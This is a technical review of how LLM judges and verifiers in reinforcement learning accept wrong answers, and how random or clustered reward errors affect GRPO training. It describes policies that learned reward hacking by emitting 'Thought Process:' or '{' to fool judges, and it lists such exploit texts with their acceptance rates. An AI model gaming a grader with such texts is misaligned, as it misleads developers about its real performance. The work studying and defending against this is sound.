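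Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from many subjects, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy drifted far from the initial model.

The team then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% with "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct, even though it had the reference answers. Language models often open a solution with such phrases, so the policy presumably only had to learn to stop after them.

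### Ten master keys

Zhao and colleagues tested ten such texts, which they call "master keys": a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the response to about 18,000 questions from three mathematical test sets (GSM8K, MATH and the 1983 to 2024 AIME problems) and two that cover general subjects (Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning). None of the ten answers any of the questions, so every acceptance is a false positive.

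| Judge | Average rate (%) | Highest rate (%) | Text and test set with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | Blank space, AIME |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | "Solution", AIME (tied with "Thought process:", GSM8K) |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 54.1 | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
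| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Su and colleagues' verifier | 1.1 | 11.5 | Blank space, NaturalReasoning |

The prompt for the general-purpose judges told them to answer NO if the solution was unclear or incomplete. Llama-3-70B still accepted a blank space on 95% of the AIME problems.

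For training, a verifier's highest false-acceptance rate matters more than its average, because a policy can repeat the one text that works. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems and "Solution" on 0.1%. The rate also depends on the type of question, so a developer who tests a judge on one type could easily miss the problem on another. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted under 1% of the master keys on Multi-subject RLVR but 28% on AIME, while GPT-4o accepted 22% on GSM8K and only 4% on AIME.

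Blocking the ten known texts wouldn't help much. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million sentences and words for text similar in meaning to the three English phrases, and tried six of the results on GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." on 50% of the GSM8K problems. Small differences in wording had large effects: it accepted "Solution:" on 37% of the problems and "The solution" on 8%.

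### Why would a judge accept "Solution"?

Larger judges are not reliably safer. When Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the false-positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. But the smallest model is not useful as a verifier, because its chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4o on ordinary responses was only 0.10, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for the others.

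The team proposes a different explanation for each range of sizes. The smallest model may only compare strings, so it rejects any response that looks different from the reference. Models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters may notice vague similarities without being able to check them, and those with 7 to 14 billion may compare the response with the reference carefully. The largest models may solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own answer, ignoring the response. The team sometimes saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this.

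To test whether the judge was solving the questions itself, the researchers removed the question from the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate of accepting master keys fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K and from 54% to zero on AIME, but only from 62% to 50% on NaturalReasoning. This large effect doesn't prove that the judge had been solving the questions. Llama-3-8B accepted 82% of the master keys on AIME, and a model that small could not solve anywhere near 82% of those problems, especially since the judges had to answer only YES or NO, without writing out any work.

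The explanation fits better when the judges do reason. In another test, four judges reasoned step by step, and the verdict was the majority of five attempts. The table gives the average false-positive rate with an immediate verdict first, then the rate with reasoning and voting (in %):

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
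| Llama-3-70B | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 |

With reasoning, all four judges accepted far more master keys on grade-school problems than on AIME problems. We would expect this if a judge solves the question, finds that its answer matches the reference, and accepts without checking the response. (Llama-3-70B still accepted 57% on AIME, though, which is probably more than the share of problems it could solve.) Without reasoning, the two Llama models accepted about as many master keys on hard problems as on easy ones, so something else must have caused this. Perhaps they accept by default when nothing in the response contradicts the reference.

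Asking a general-purpose judge to reason is not a dependable defence against trivial text. It helped three of the four judges on the general subjects, but it raised the overall rate at which Qwen2.5-7B accepted wrong answers from 13% to 40%.

Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out of the judge's prompt for mathematics, but the judge can then no longer detect an answer that merely repeats the question.

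### Adding unfinished solutions to the training data

The team also trained verifiers to reject master keys. They started with the 160,000 examples from Su and colleagues and picked 20,000 of the questions at random. They had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each and kept only the first sentence, which usually just restated the task. One, for example, was about finding three statistics on students' donations but gave none of them. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as incorrect, added them to the original examples, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined set. None of the ten master keys appeared in the added examples.

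The resulting verifiers, called Master-RMs, accept almost no master keys. The smaller one accepts them 0.1% of the time on average and at most 2.9% for any combination of text and test set, while the larger one averages 0.8% and reaches 5.4%. But most of the improvement came from ordinary verifier training. Qwen2.5-7B averages 12.6% before any training, and Su and colleagues' verifier, trained from that model on the same 160,000 examples without the extra ones, averages 1.1%. The extra examples mainly helped on NaturalReasoning, where Su and colleagues' verifier had accepted some master keys more than 10% of the time.

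There is little sign that training a verifier to reject more answers also makes it reject correct ones. Five of the researchers labelled 500 ordinary responses by hand, and the smaller Master-RM's chance-corrected agreement with the majority label was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's. Su and colleagues' verifier reached 0.91. On VerifyBench (Yan et al.), the smaller Master-RM scored 94.5% and the larger one 95.2%, compared with 95.0% for Su and colleagues' verifier.

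Zhao and colleagues tested the Master-RMs only on fixed texts, which is the main gap in the evidence. A policy in training can try many other texts, including ones that look nothing like the opening of a solution. They didn't run the obvious test, which was to repeat the collapsed training run with a Master-RM as the judge.

Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu tested a similar remedy in *AdvJudge-Zero* by searching for short texts that fool a judge, fine-tuning the judge to reject them, and using it for reinforcement learning. This prevented all eight of the collapses caused by false positives. But a new search found other texts that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. This kind of training seems to remove the errors a policy would find first, but not all errors.

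Another possible defence is to combine several judges. *CARE* (2026) does this with a statistical model that estimates which biases the judges share, and reports that this protects against attacks that add a few tokens. Gupta and Joshi note that it neutralised two master keys but that nobody has tested it in reinforcement learning.

### A more accurate verifier that the policy learned to fool

Huang and colleagues found the same weakness while trying to recover correct answers that rules reject. Rules did much worse outside mathematics, accepting only 35% to 58% of correct responses to a set of general science questions. Recall also fell when stronger models wrote the responses, so the problem would get worse as policies improved.

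Their solution was a hybrid verifier, in which a language model rechecks every response that Math-Verify rejects. They first used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B without further training. They also made a more accurate version, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, by having the original model judge real responses and fine-tuning it on about 20,000 outputs whose verdict agreed with GPT-4o's.

On paper the training worked. On responses that Math-Verify had rejected, precision rose from 68% to 73% and recall from 49% to 62%. General-Verifier did better still, with 90% and 86%. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each hybrid verifier. The table gives the average over six mathematics benchmarks for the two mathematical training sets, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for the third:

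| Verifier during training | DeepscaleR (mathematics) | Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then the untrained 1.5B model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules, then General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The hybrid with the untrained model beat rules alone by 2.3 points and added about 26% to the training time. The more accurate version of the same model gave worse results, and on science the policy finished slightly below its starting score. The mathematics figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't reflect how badly the DeepscaleR run ended.

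In that run, the reward rose sharply at around step 450. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade the policy's responses to check whether the policy had improved. GPT-4o's score fell steeply towards the end of the run while the verifier's reward stayed high, and the policy's benchmark accuracy collapsed. The reward also diverged from GPT-4o's score at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on the science questions. GPT-4o itself sometimes accepts trivial text, so the true gap may have been larger.

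The policy had learned to write either a single symbol, usually "{", or a long string of random characters. In one example, the question was 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, the reference was 0.3, and the response was "{". In its output, the verifier interpreted the symbol as the set {0.3}, treated a one-number set as equivalent to that number, and accepted the response.

The rules in the hybrid verifier did not prevent this. Math-Verify would reject "{" every time, but the hybrid sends every response that Math-Verify rejects to the language model. *INTELLECT-3* and TinyV also apply rules first and a model second, so they too depend on the model to reject trivial text.

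### The same model at 1% and 67%

Huang and colleagues then tested 16 verifiers on 471 mathematics problems with 13 kinds of text. These included symbols, random characters, single words such as "True", fake system messages, and claims that the answer is correct followed by an empty explanation. The table shows some of the results:

| Verifier | Prompt includes the question? | Average rate (%) | Highest rate (%) |
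|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | No | 23.7 | 77.9 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Yes | 18.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | 12.3 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | No | 12.0 | 37.8 |
| General-Verifier | Yes | 7.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| xVerify-3B | Yes | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| xVerify-0.5B | Yes | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Qwen2.5-72B looks safe in this table, but it accepted 67% of the master keys in Zhao and colleagues' study. The prompts probably explain most of the difference. Huang and colleagues left the question out of the prompt for judges without verifier training and told them to reject nonsensical answers. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate in mathematics was also between zero and 3%. The low rate in this table therefore doesn't apply to prompts that include the question, as most verifier prompts do.

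A difference in prompts may also account for some or all of the increase that Huang and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning. The average rate at which their 1.5-billion-parameter model was fooled rose from 12.3% to 18.8% after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned version was given the question and the original was not.

xVerify's low rates are more convincing because its prompt did include the question. Huang and colleagues followed up with a training run that used xVerify-3B as the second check. The reward never differed from GPT-4o's score by more than 0.004, and the policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME was still at its highest, 21.7%, at step 550. This is only one run with one policy, but it is the kind of test that the Master-RMs lack.

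Their explanation is that xVerify outputs its verdict directly, while a verifier that reasons first can reason its way to accepting a wrong answer, as in the "{" example. This can't fully explain the results, because the Llama-3 judges in the other study also gave immediate verdicts and were the easiest to fool. The verifiers that did well across the two studies (xVerify, the Master-RMs and Su and colleagues' verifier) were all trained for verification and give an immediate verdict.

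Neither study tested CompassVerifier, SCI-Verifier or CoSineVerifier. The last two are the most important omissions because they are among the most accurate verifiers on the benchmarks and both can reason before they decide. Their accuracy is weak evidence of how they would handle trivial text such as "{".

### Why accuracy benchmarks miss this

Zhao and colleagues also ran their judges on Yan and colleagues' two benchmarks. Here are those scores beside the master-key results (in %):

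| Judge | VerifyBench (Yan et al.) accuracy | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy | Master keys accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues' verifier | 95.0 | 82.5 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0 | 85.3 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3 | 78.3 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 84.3 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5 | 77.1 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1 | 80.2 | 12.6 |
| General-Verifier | 67.7 | 50.2 | 9.7 |

Su and colleagues' verifier and Qwen2.5-72B differ by 14 items out of 2,000 on the ordinary benchmark, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts about 60 times as many master keys. General-Verifier has by far the lowest accuracy but accepts master keys at one of the lower rates.

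The benchmarks can't show this difference because their items are real attempts at the questions. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how often an ordinary model writes trivial text instead. They searched 174,760 responses to mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 14 kinds of trivial text, including reasoning openers and all 13 kinds from the earlier probe, and found 19 cases. At that rate, a random sample of 2,000 responses would probably contain none. Even if a benchmark of that size included ten, a verifier that accepted all of them would lose only half a percentage point of accuracy.

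Even VerifierBench's Invalid items come from ordinary models. A policy in training differs from these models because a response it rarely gives can become its usual one.

Choosing a verifier by accuracy can mean choosing the one that is easier to fool. Lyu and colleagues used responses from their own policy to retest the two 1.5-billion-parameter verifiers from Huang and colleagues. The fine-tuned version had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% and the original 93.3%, but the fine-tuned version accepted "{" on 63% of the problems and the original on only 13%. Each verifier had its own prompt, so fine-tuning may not be the only cause of the difference.

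### Rates for models from 2026

Few rates have been published for 2026 models. Lyu and colleagues tested two open-weight ones on 471 mathematics problems, using one fixed example of each of their 14 kinds of trivial text as the answer to every problem. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of the problems and "Thought process:" on 3.2%, and it rejected the other 12 texts almost every time. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% and "True" on 0.4%, and it rejected the other 12 texts every time.

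Trivial text can therefore still make newer models accept wrong answers, though Qwen3.8 is nearly safe from this. Testing only a few texts can also miss the problem, since Qwen3.6 would have looked almost as safe as Qwen3.8 in a test without "{".

There seem to be no published rates for the closed models of 2026. The figures for GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are a poor substitute because those models are old and their rates varied widely with the question and the text.

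### Testing a verifier for trivial text

A developer can run this test without waiting for a new benchmark. It needs no human labelling, because a response such as a colon is wrong for practically every question. Words like "True" and "Yes" need more care, since they are the right answer to some questions. If a verifier accepts a text on none of 471 questions, it would probably accept that text on less than about 0.6% of similar questions.

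The test should use the same prompt, settings and answer extraction as the training run, because acceptance rates can depend on the setup. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted symbols 8% of the time when it wasn't shown the question, while Lyu and colleagues measured 69% for "{" with their setup. The results should list each text separately, since a low average can hide one that nearly always fools the verifier. Gupta and Joshi also recommend that researchers report the results of such probes alongside ordinary error rates.

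Two simple checks during training would also help. The first is to reject any response without a boxed answer before it reaches the judge. This would have stopped a bare "Thought Process:", although a policy could still learn to put trivial text inside the box. The second is to track response length and read a few responses from each checkpoint. A sudden drop to 30 tokens is easy to notice, but only reading would catch a policy that writes long strings of random characters.

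## What do random verifier errors do to training?

Random verifier errors, such as a judge accepting one wrong answer in twenty whatever the answer is, mostly slow training, by a factor that depends on J. A policy can't learn to trigger these errors the way it can learn to write "{" when that text keeps earning a reward. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if training stops early or a penalty holds the policy near its starting point. Errors that cluster on particular questions can do more lasting harm.

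### How errors shrink the learning signal

Suppose that the verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. Let r* be the reward that a response deserves, 1 or 0, and r the reward that it gets. A wrong response earns a reward with probability FPR (the false-positive rate), and a correct one with probability 1 − FNR (FNR being the false-negative rate). One formula covers both cases:

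$$E[r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + J\,r^*$$

If a share s of the responses to a question are correct, their average reward is FPR + Js. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, so the constant cancels and the expected result is

$$J\,(r^* - s)$$

With a perfect verifier, it would be r* − s. If J is positive, the errors shrink the signal to J times its original size but don't change the average direction of learning.

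With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 30%, J is 0.6. A correct response then receives an average reward of 0.7, and a wrong one 0.1. If half the responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.4, so correct responses average 0.3 above the mean and wrong ones 0.3 below it. Without verifier errors, both distances would be 0.5.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors also change. According to El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, the signal shrinks by J times the ratio of the clean standard deviation to the noisy one. For the same two error rates, this works out as follows:

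| Share of responses that are correct | Signal left, without the division | Signal left, with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 39% |
| 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 95% | 60% | 28% |

Random verifier errors make the rewards on very hard and very easy questions more varied, so those questions lose much of the extra weight they normally get from dividing by the spread of the rewards.

The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was 0.90. Gupta and Joshi take that figure from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where a language-model verifier had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, for a J of only 0.50. If both verifiers made their errors at random, the rule-based checker would provide nearly twice the signal.

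### Why hard questions suffer most

A verifier's precision falls on harder questions even if its error rates stay the same, as the example in the first section showed. If the policy solves a question 5% of the time, a verifier that accepts every correct response and 10% of wrong ones rewards 50 correct and 95 wrong responses out of every 1,000. Only about 34% of the rewarded responses are correct.

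The policy can still learn from these rewards. A correct response is ten times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong response, and random errors spread the undeserved rewards over many different wrong answers, so the correct answer becomes more likely over enough samples.

A single group is much less reliable. With 16 responses per group, 44% of groups contain no correct response, and in 81% of those the verifier accepts at least one wrong response. The verifier therefore rewards only wrong answers in about 36% of all groups. A perfect verifier would give every response in these groups zero reward, so they would have no effect on training. Instead, they push the policy towards the wrong answers the verifier happened to accept.

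Some training methods make this worse by giving more weight to rare successes. Budianu and Bejar's *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* examines one that weights each success by the ratio of failures to successes in its group. When only one of 16 responses is accepted, that response gets a weight of 15, compared with an advantage of 3.87 in GRPO.

### Slower learning or a worse model?

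Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether errors change only the speed of learning or also where it ends. In the simplest version of their model, the policy gives either a good or a bad answer to a question, with probability b of a bad one. Under GRPO, b changes over time as

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If J is positive, bad answers die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, bad answers take over. A question that the policy never solves stays unsolved, since it has no good answers to reinforce.

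On this account, errors change the speed of learning but not the final result. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training without errors. Their estimate leaves out the change in σ, so the delay can be longer on very hard or very easy questions. In the example with a J of 0.6 and a success rate of 5%, learning is initially about 2.6 times slower, compared with 1.7 times when the change in σ is ignored.

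They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight responses per problem. Unit tests decided whether each program was correct, and the researchers then flipped the rewards at random. The starting model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. Each result below is an average of five runs of 1,410 steps:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
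|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The gains fit the theory fairly well. With a J of 0.7, the policy gained 72% as much as it did without errors. With a J of 0.3, it gained 40% or 23% as much, depending on the type of error. At −0.1, the policy collapsed much faster than expected for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues point out that a failing policy may write responses that exceed the length limit and automatically receive zero, which would lower J further.

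Judging by the two runs with a J of 0.3, false positives seem to harm training more than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to how quickly the last mistakes disappear, but that part of their analysis predicts faster progress late in training when there are no false negatives, which would favor the verifier that makes only false positives. The factor J/σ in their equation is a better explanation. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, it is 1.56 for the verifier that makes only false negatives and 0.68 for the one that makes only false positives. When most responses are wrong, frequent false positives make the rewards vary a lot, which raises σ, and GRPO divides by σ.

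The order of the two values reverses when the policy solves 87.2% of the problems. False positives should therefore harm training more on hard questions and false negatives more on easy ones, at least when the errors are random.

Whether final accuracy eventually recovers is less clear. The experiment ended after two passes through the training data, and Rad and colleagues don't claim to know where the curves would have met. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction with two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and found that the accuracy gap persisted even with much more compute. That result doesn't directly refute the theory, which is about more training steps, because the extra compute went into more responses per question.

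A penalty for drifting from the starting model can also make the loss permanent. The policy stops improving when the penalty offsets the reward signal, which happens earlier if errors weaken that signal. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the final accuracy is then strictly lower, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the penalty's weight. In their formula, with a weight of 1, a policy that starts at 30% accuracy on a question ends near 100% without errors and at about 59% with the 10% and 30% error rates. With a weight of 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, it ends above 99.9% in both cases. Under such a weak penalty, a large loss in practice more likely means that training ended too soon or went wrong in a way the formula leaves out.

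### How much random error can training tolerate?

Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on a random share of the questions, so every wrong answer to those questions earned a reward and every right one earned nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of the questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips, even though J averaged only 0.2 over all questions. At 50%, where J is zero, the policy didn't learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at just 30%, where J was still 0.4.

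A high score for a Qwen model on MATH-500 is weak evidence that training tolerates verifier errors. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about why the Qwen model improved. It may have seen the test questions before, or training may have strengthened habits it already had. Either could make a noisy verifier look better than it is.

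*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) used programming tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of the groups kept the best validation score within 2 points of the clean run's. Flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it more, by 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though J was higher. This is probably because flipping a whole group leaves identical rewards identical, so a group of wrong answers still has no effect. Individual flips can make the rewards in such a group differ. With eight wrong responses and a 10% flip rate, there is a 57% chance that at least one earns a reward.

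Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately. These are the highest average unit-test scores during each run:

| False-negative rate | FPR 5% | FPR 15% | FPR 30% | FPR 40% | FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
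| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

The score hardly changes until J falls to about 0.2, then drops quickly. Using each run's best score during training probably hides some of the damage, and nearly every cell comes from a single run. Swapping the false-positive and false-negative rates gives ten pairs of runs with equal J. The run with more false negatives did better in six pairs, the run with more false positives in three, and one pair tied. Plesner and colleagues conclude that these results don't establish a general preference for either kind of error.

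Gupta and Joshi's results with real verifiers are less reassuring. Their best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The latter is below the 0.781 in the bottom right corner of the table, where the reward carried no information. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but the small model's errors were probably not random.

### Wrong references from the model's own mistakes

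Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier claims that a model can learn almost as well from entirely wrong reference answers as from correct ones. They found that the supposedly wrong data contained correct answers. When they built wrong references from a model's apparent mistakes, 16.4% were correct, because the original answer key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form.

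After removing these, they trained on references that were wrong. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss across five mathematics benchmarks of 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. The trained models also scored below the untrained model when each had several attempts at a problem. In Text2SQL, where a model turns questions into database queries, training on real annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12% compared with clean data.

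The subset question shows why such references can do lasting harm. Suppose the policy answers 524,288 in 40% of its responses, omits the empty set and answers 524,287 in 20%, and gives other wrong answers in the rest. If the stored reference is 524,287, a verifier that compares answers perfectly will reject every correct response and accept a third of the wrong ones. J is then −0.33 for this question, and the only responses rewarded are those that omit the empty set.

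Wrong references that the policy never matches, such as the absurd ones discussed earlier, don't have this effect. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* calls these references inactive, and calls wrong references that the policy can match active. The number of errors in an answer key is a poor guide to the harm unless active and inactive errors are counted separately. A developer could estimate the share of active errors by checking the questions on which the policy often matches the reference but a stronger model gives a different answer.

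These results conflict less with the findings that training tolerates errors than the papers' titles suggest. Lv and colleagues rewarded all wrong answers on a question whose rewards were flipped, while Zhu and Kang rewarded the same wrong answer every time. Both papers also report modest losses at low error rates. An answer key with 10% errors lowers scores by a point or two, about the size of many gains researchers report from better verifiers.

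Even persistent errors don't always harm the policy. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied unit tests that accept the same wrong programs every time. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors raised the training reward by 8.4 points and left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy doesn't seem to have learned to seek out such programs.

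### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, they can change the rewards to compensate. Cai and colleagues propose two ways of doing this. The backward correction replaces each reward with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 30%, an accepted response gets a corrected reward of 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.17. Correct responses then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But the correction divides by J, which shrinks as the error rates rise. With rates of 40% and 50%, J is 0.1 and the two rewards become 6 and −4, so each random error changes the reward by 10.

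The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It weights an accepted response by that rate and a rejected one by that rate minus one, here 0.3 and −0.7. The average weight is then 0 for a correct response and −0.6 for a wrong one, a difference equal to J. The signal is still weaker than with a perfect verifier, but its direction is right and the weights don't become large when J is small.

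Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the answers that the rules reject to a small language model, which can recognise, for example, that 12/36 equals a reference answer of 1/3. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the corrections improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points over rules alone.

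El Mansouri and colleagues tested the backward correction with artificial flips, using a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 40%, accuracy was as follows (in %):

| Policy | Test | No errors | Errors | Errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
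| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

All five runs had the same J, but their losses ranged from 0.2 to 27.4 points. Gupta and Joshi note that the team trained without the usual clipping of large changes, and that restoring it raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points in a short test. Part of the loss may therefore come from the training setup.

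Once the algorithm subtracts the group's mean, the false-positive rate cancels and the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. The developer could get the same result by giving the noisy reward more weight relative to the penalty. With lighter noise, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with the correction, compared with 65.7% when it was trained without any verifier errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a form of regularisation, but the extra weight on the reward would also explain the gain. An error-free run with the same extra weight would be a fairer comparison.

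Standard GRPO cancels the backward correction because it divides by the standard deviation, which grows by the same factor. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore add an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors. When they left this estimate out, accuracy with one reward model fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. The drop more likely reflects chance variation between runs than a need for the estimate, as they concluded, because by their own argument the two runs should have made the same updates. The drop is also larger than the gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points from the full correction.

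Both corrections assume that every correct response has the same chance of rejection. That assumption fails when a reference is wrong, because the verifier then rejects every correct response to that question but none of the correct responses to other questions. An average error rate doesn't identify which questions have wrong references. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction on their wrong references, it failed even with the true error rates.

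Estimating a verifier's error rates requires labelled responses. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a developer observes during training is not, in general, enough to detect which accepted responses are wrong, so they use audits of correctness. El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong examples by changing numbers in correct answers. These examples may be easier for a reward model to reject than real mistakes, so the estimated false-positive rates could be too low.

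### Do errors strike independently within a group?

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how often errors occur together. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote eight responses to each of 24,998 mathematics questions, and rule-based checkers judged them. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, where zero would mean that they were unrelated. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight responses with that correlation carry as much information about the verifier's errors as

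$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions, 0.59 for symbolic expressions and 0.69 for square roots. This is plausible, since a checker that can't match one form of a root will probably fail on the next response that uses it.

The figure doesn't prove that one error causes another. Questions differ in difficulty, and the policy tends to get all eight responses to a question right or all eight wrong. Xin acknowledges that this could account for some of the correlation. The calculation also used the rules' verdicts rather than human labels, so it may not fully separate the checker's errors from the policy's.

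The J formula can still hold for each question separately, but an average J can then be misleading. For example, two verifiers might both reject 10% of correct responses and accept no wrong ones, so both have an average J of 0.9. The first rejects correct responses at random, so every question keeps about 90% of its signal. The second rejects every correct response to a tenth of the questions and none to the rest, so the policy learns nothing from those questions, however long it trains. Xu and colleagues similarly found that Prime Verifier gave zero to every response on questions that the policy had sometimes solved.

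The choice between rule-based checkers may matter less in training than audits of artificial rewrites suggest. Xin compared four simple checkers on the policy's real responses. Switching between any two of them changed the sign of at least one response's advantage in at most 0.83% of the groups. In the earlier audit, two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the rewrites. Xin tested different checkers, which may all make the same errors, but most of the policy's boxed answers were evidently easy to match.

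A developer can tell random errors from clustered ones by labelling several responses to each question. For example, labelling eight responses to each of 50 questions would show whether the errors are concentrated on a few questions or spread across many. Labelling one response to each of 400 questions would give a more precise average error rate, but wouldn't show whether the errors cluster by question.

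## When does a model learn to exploit its verifier?

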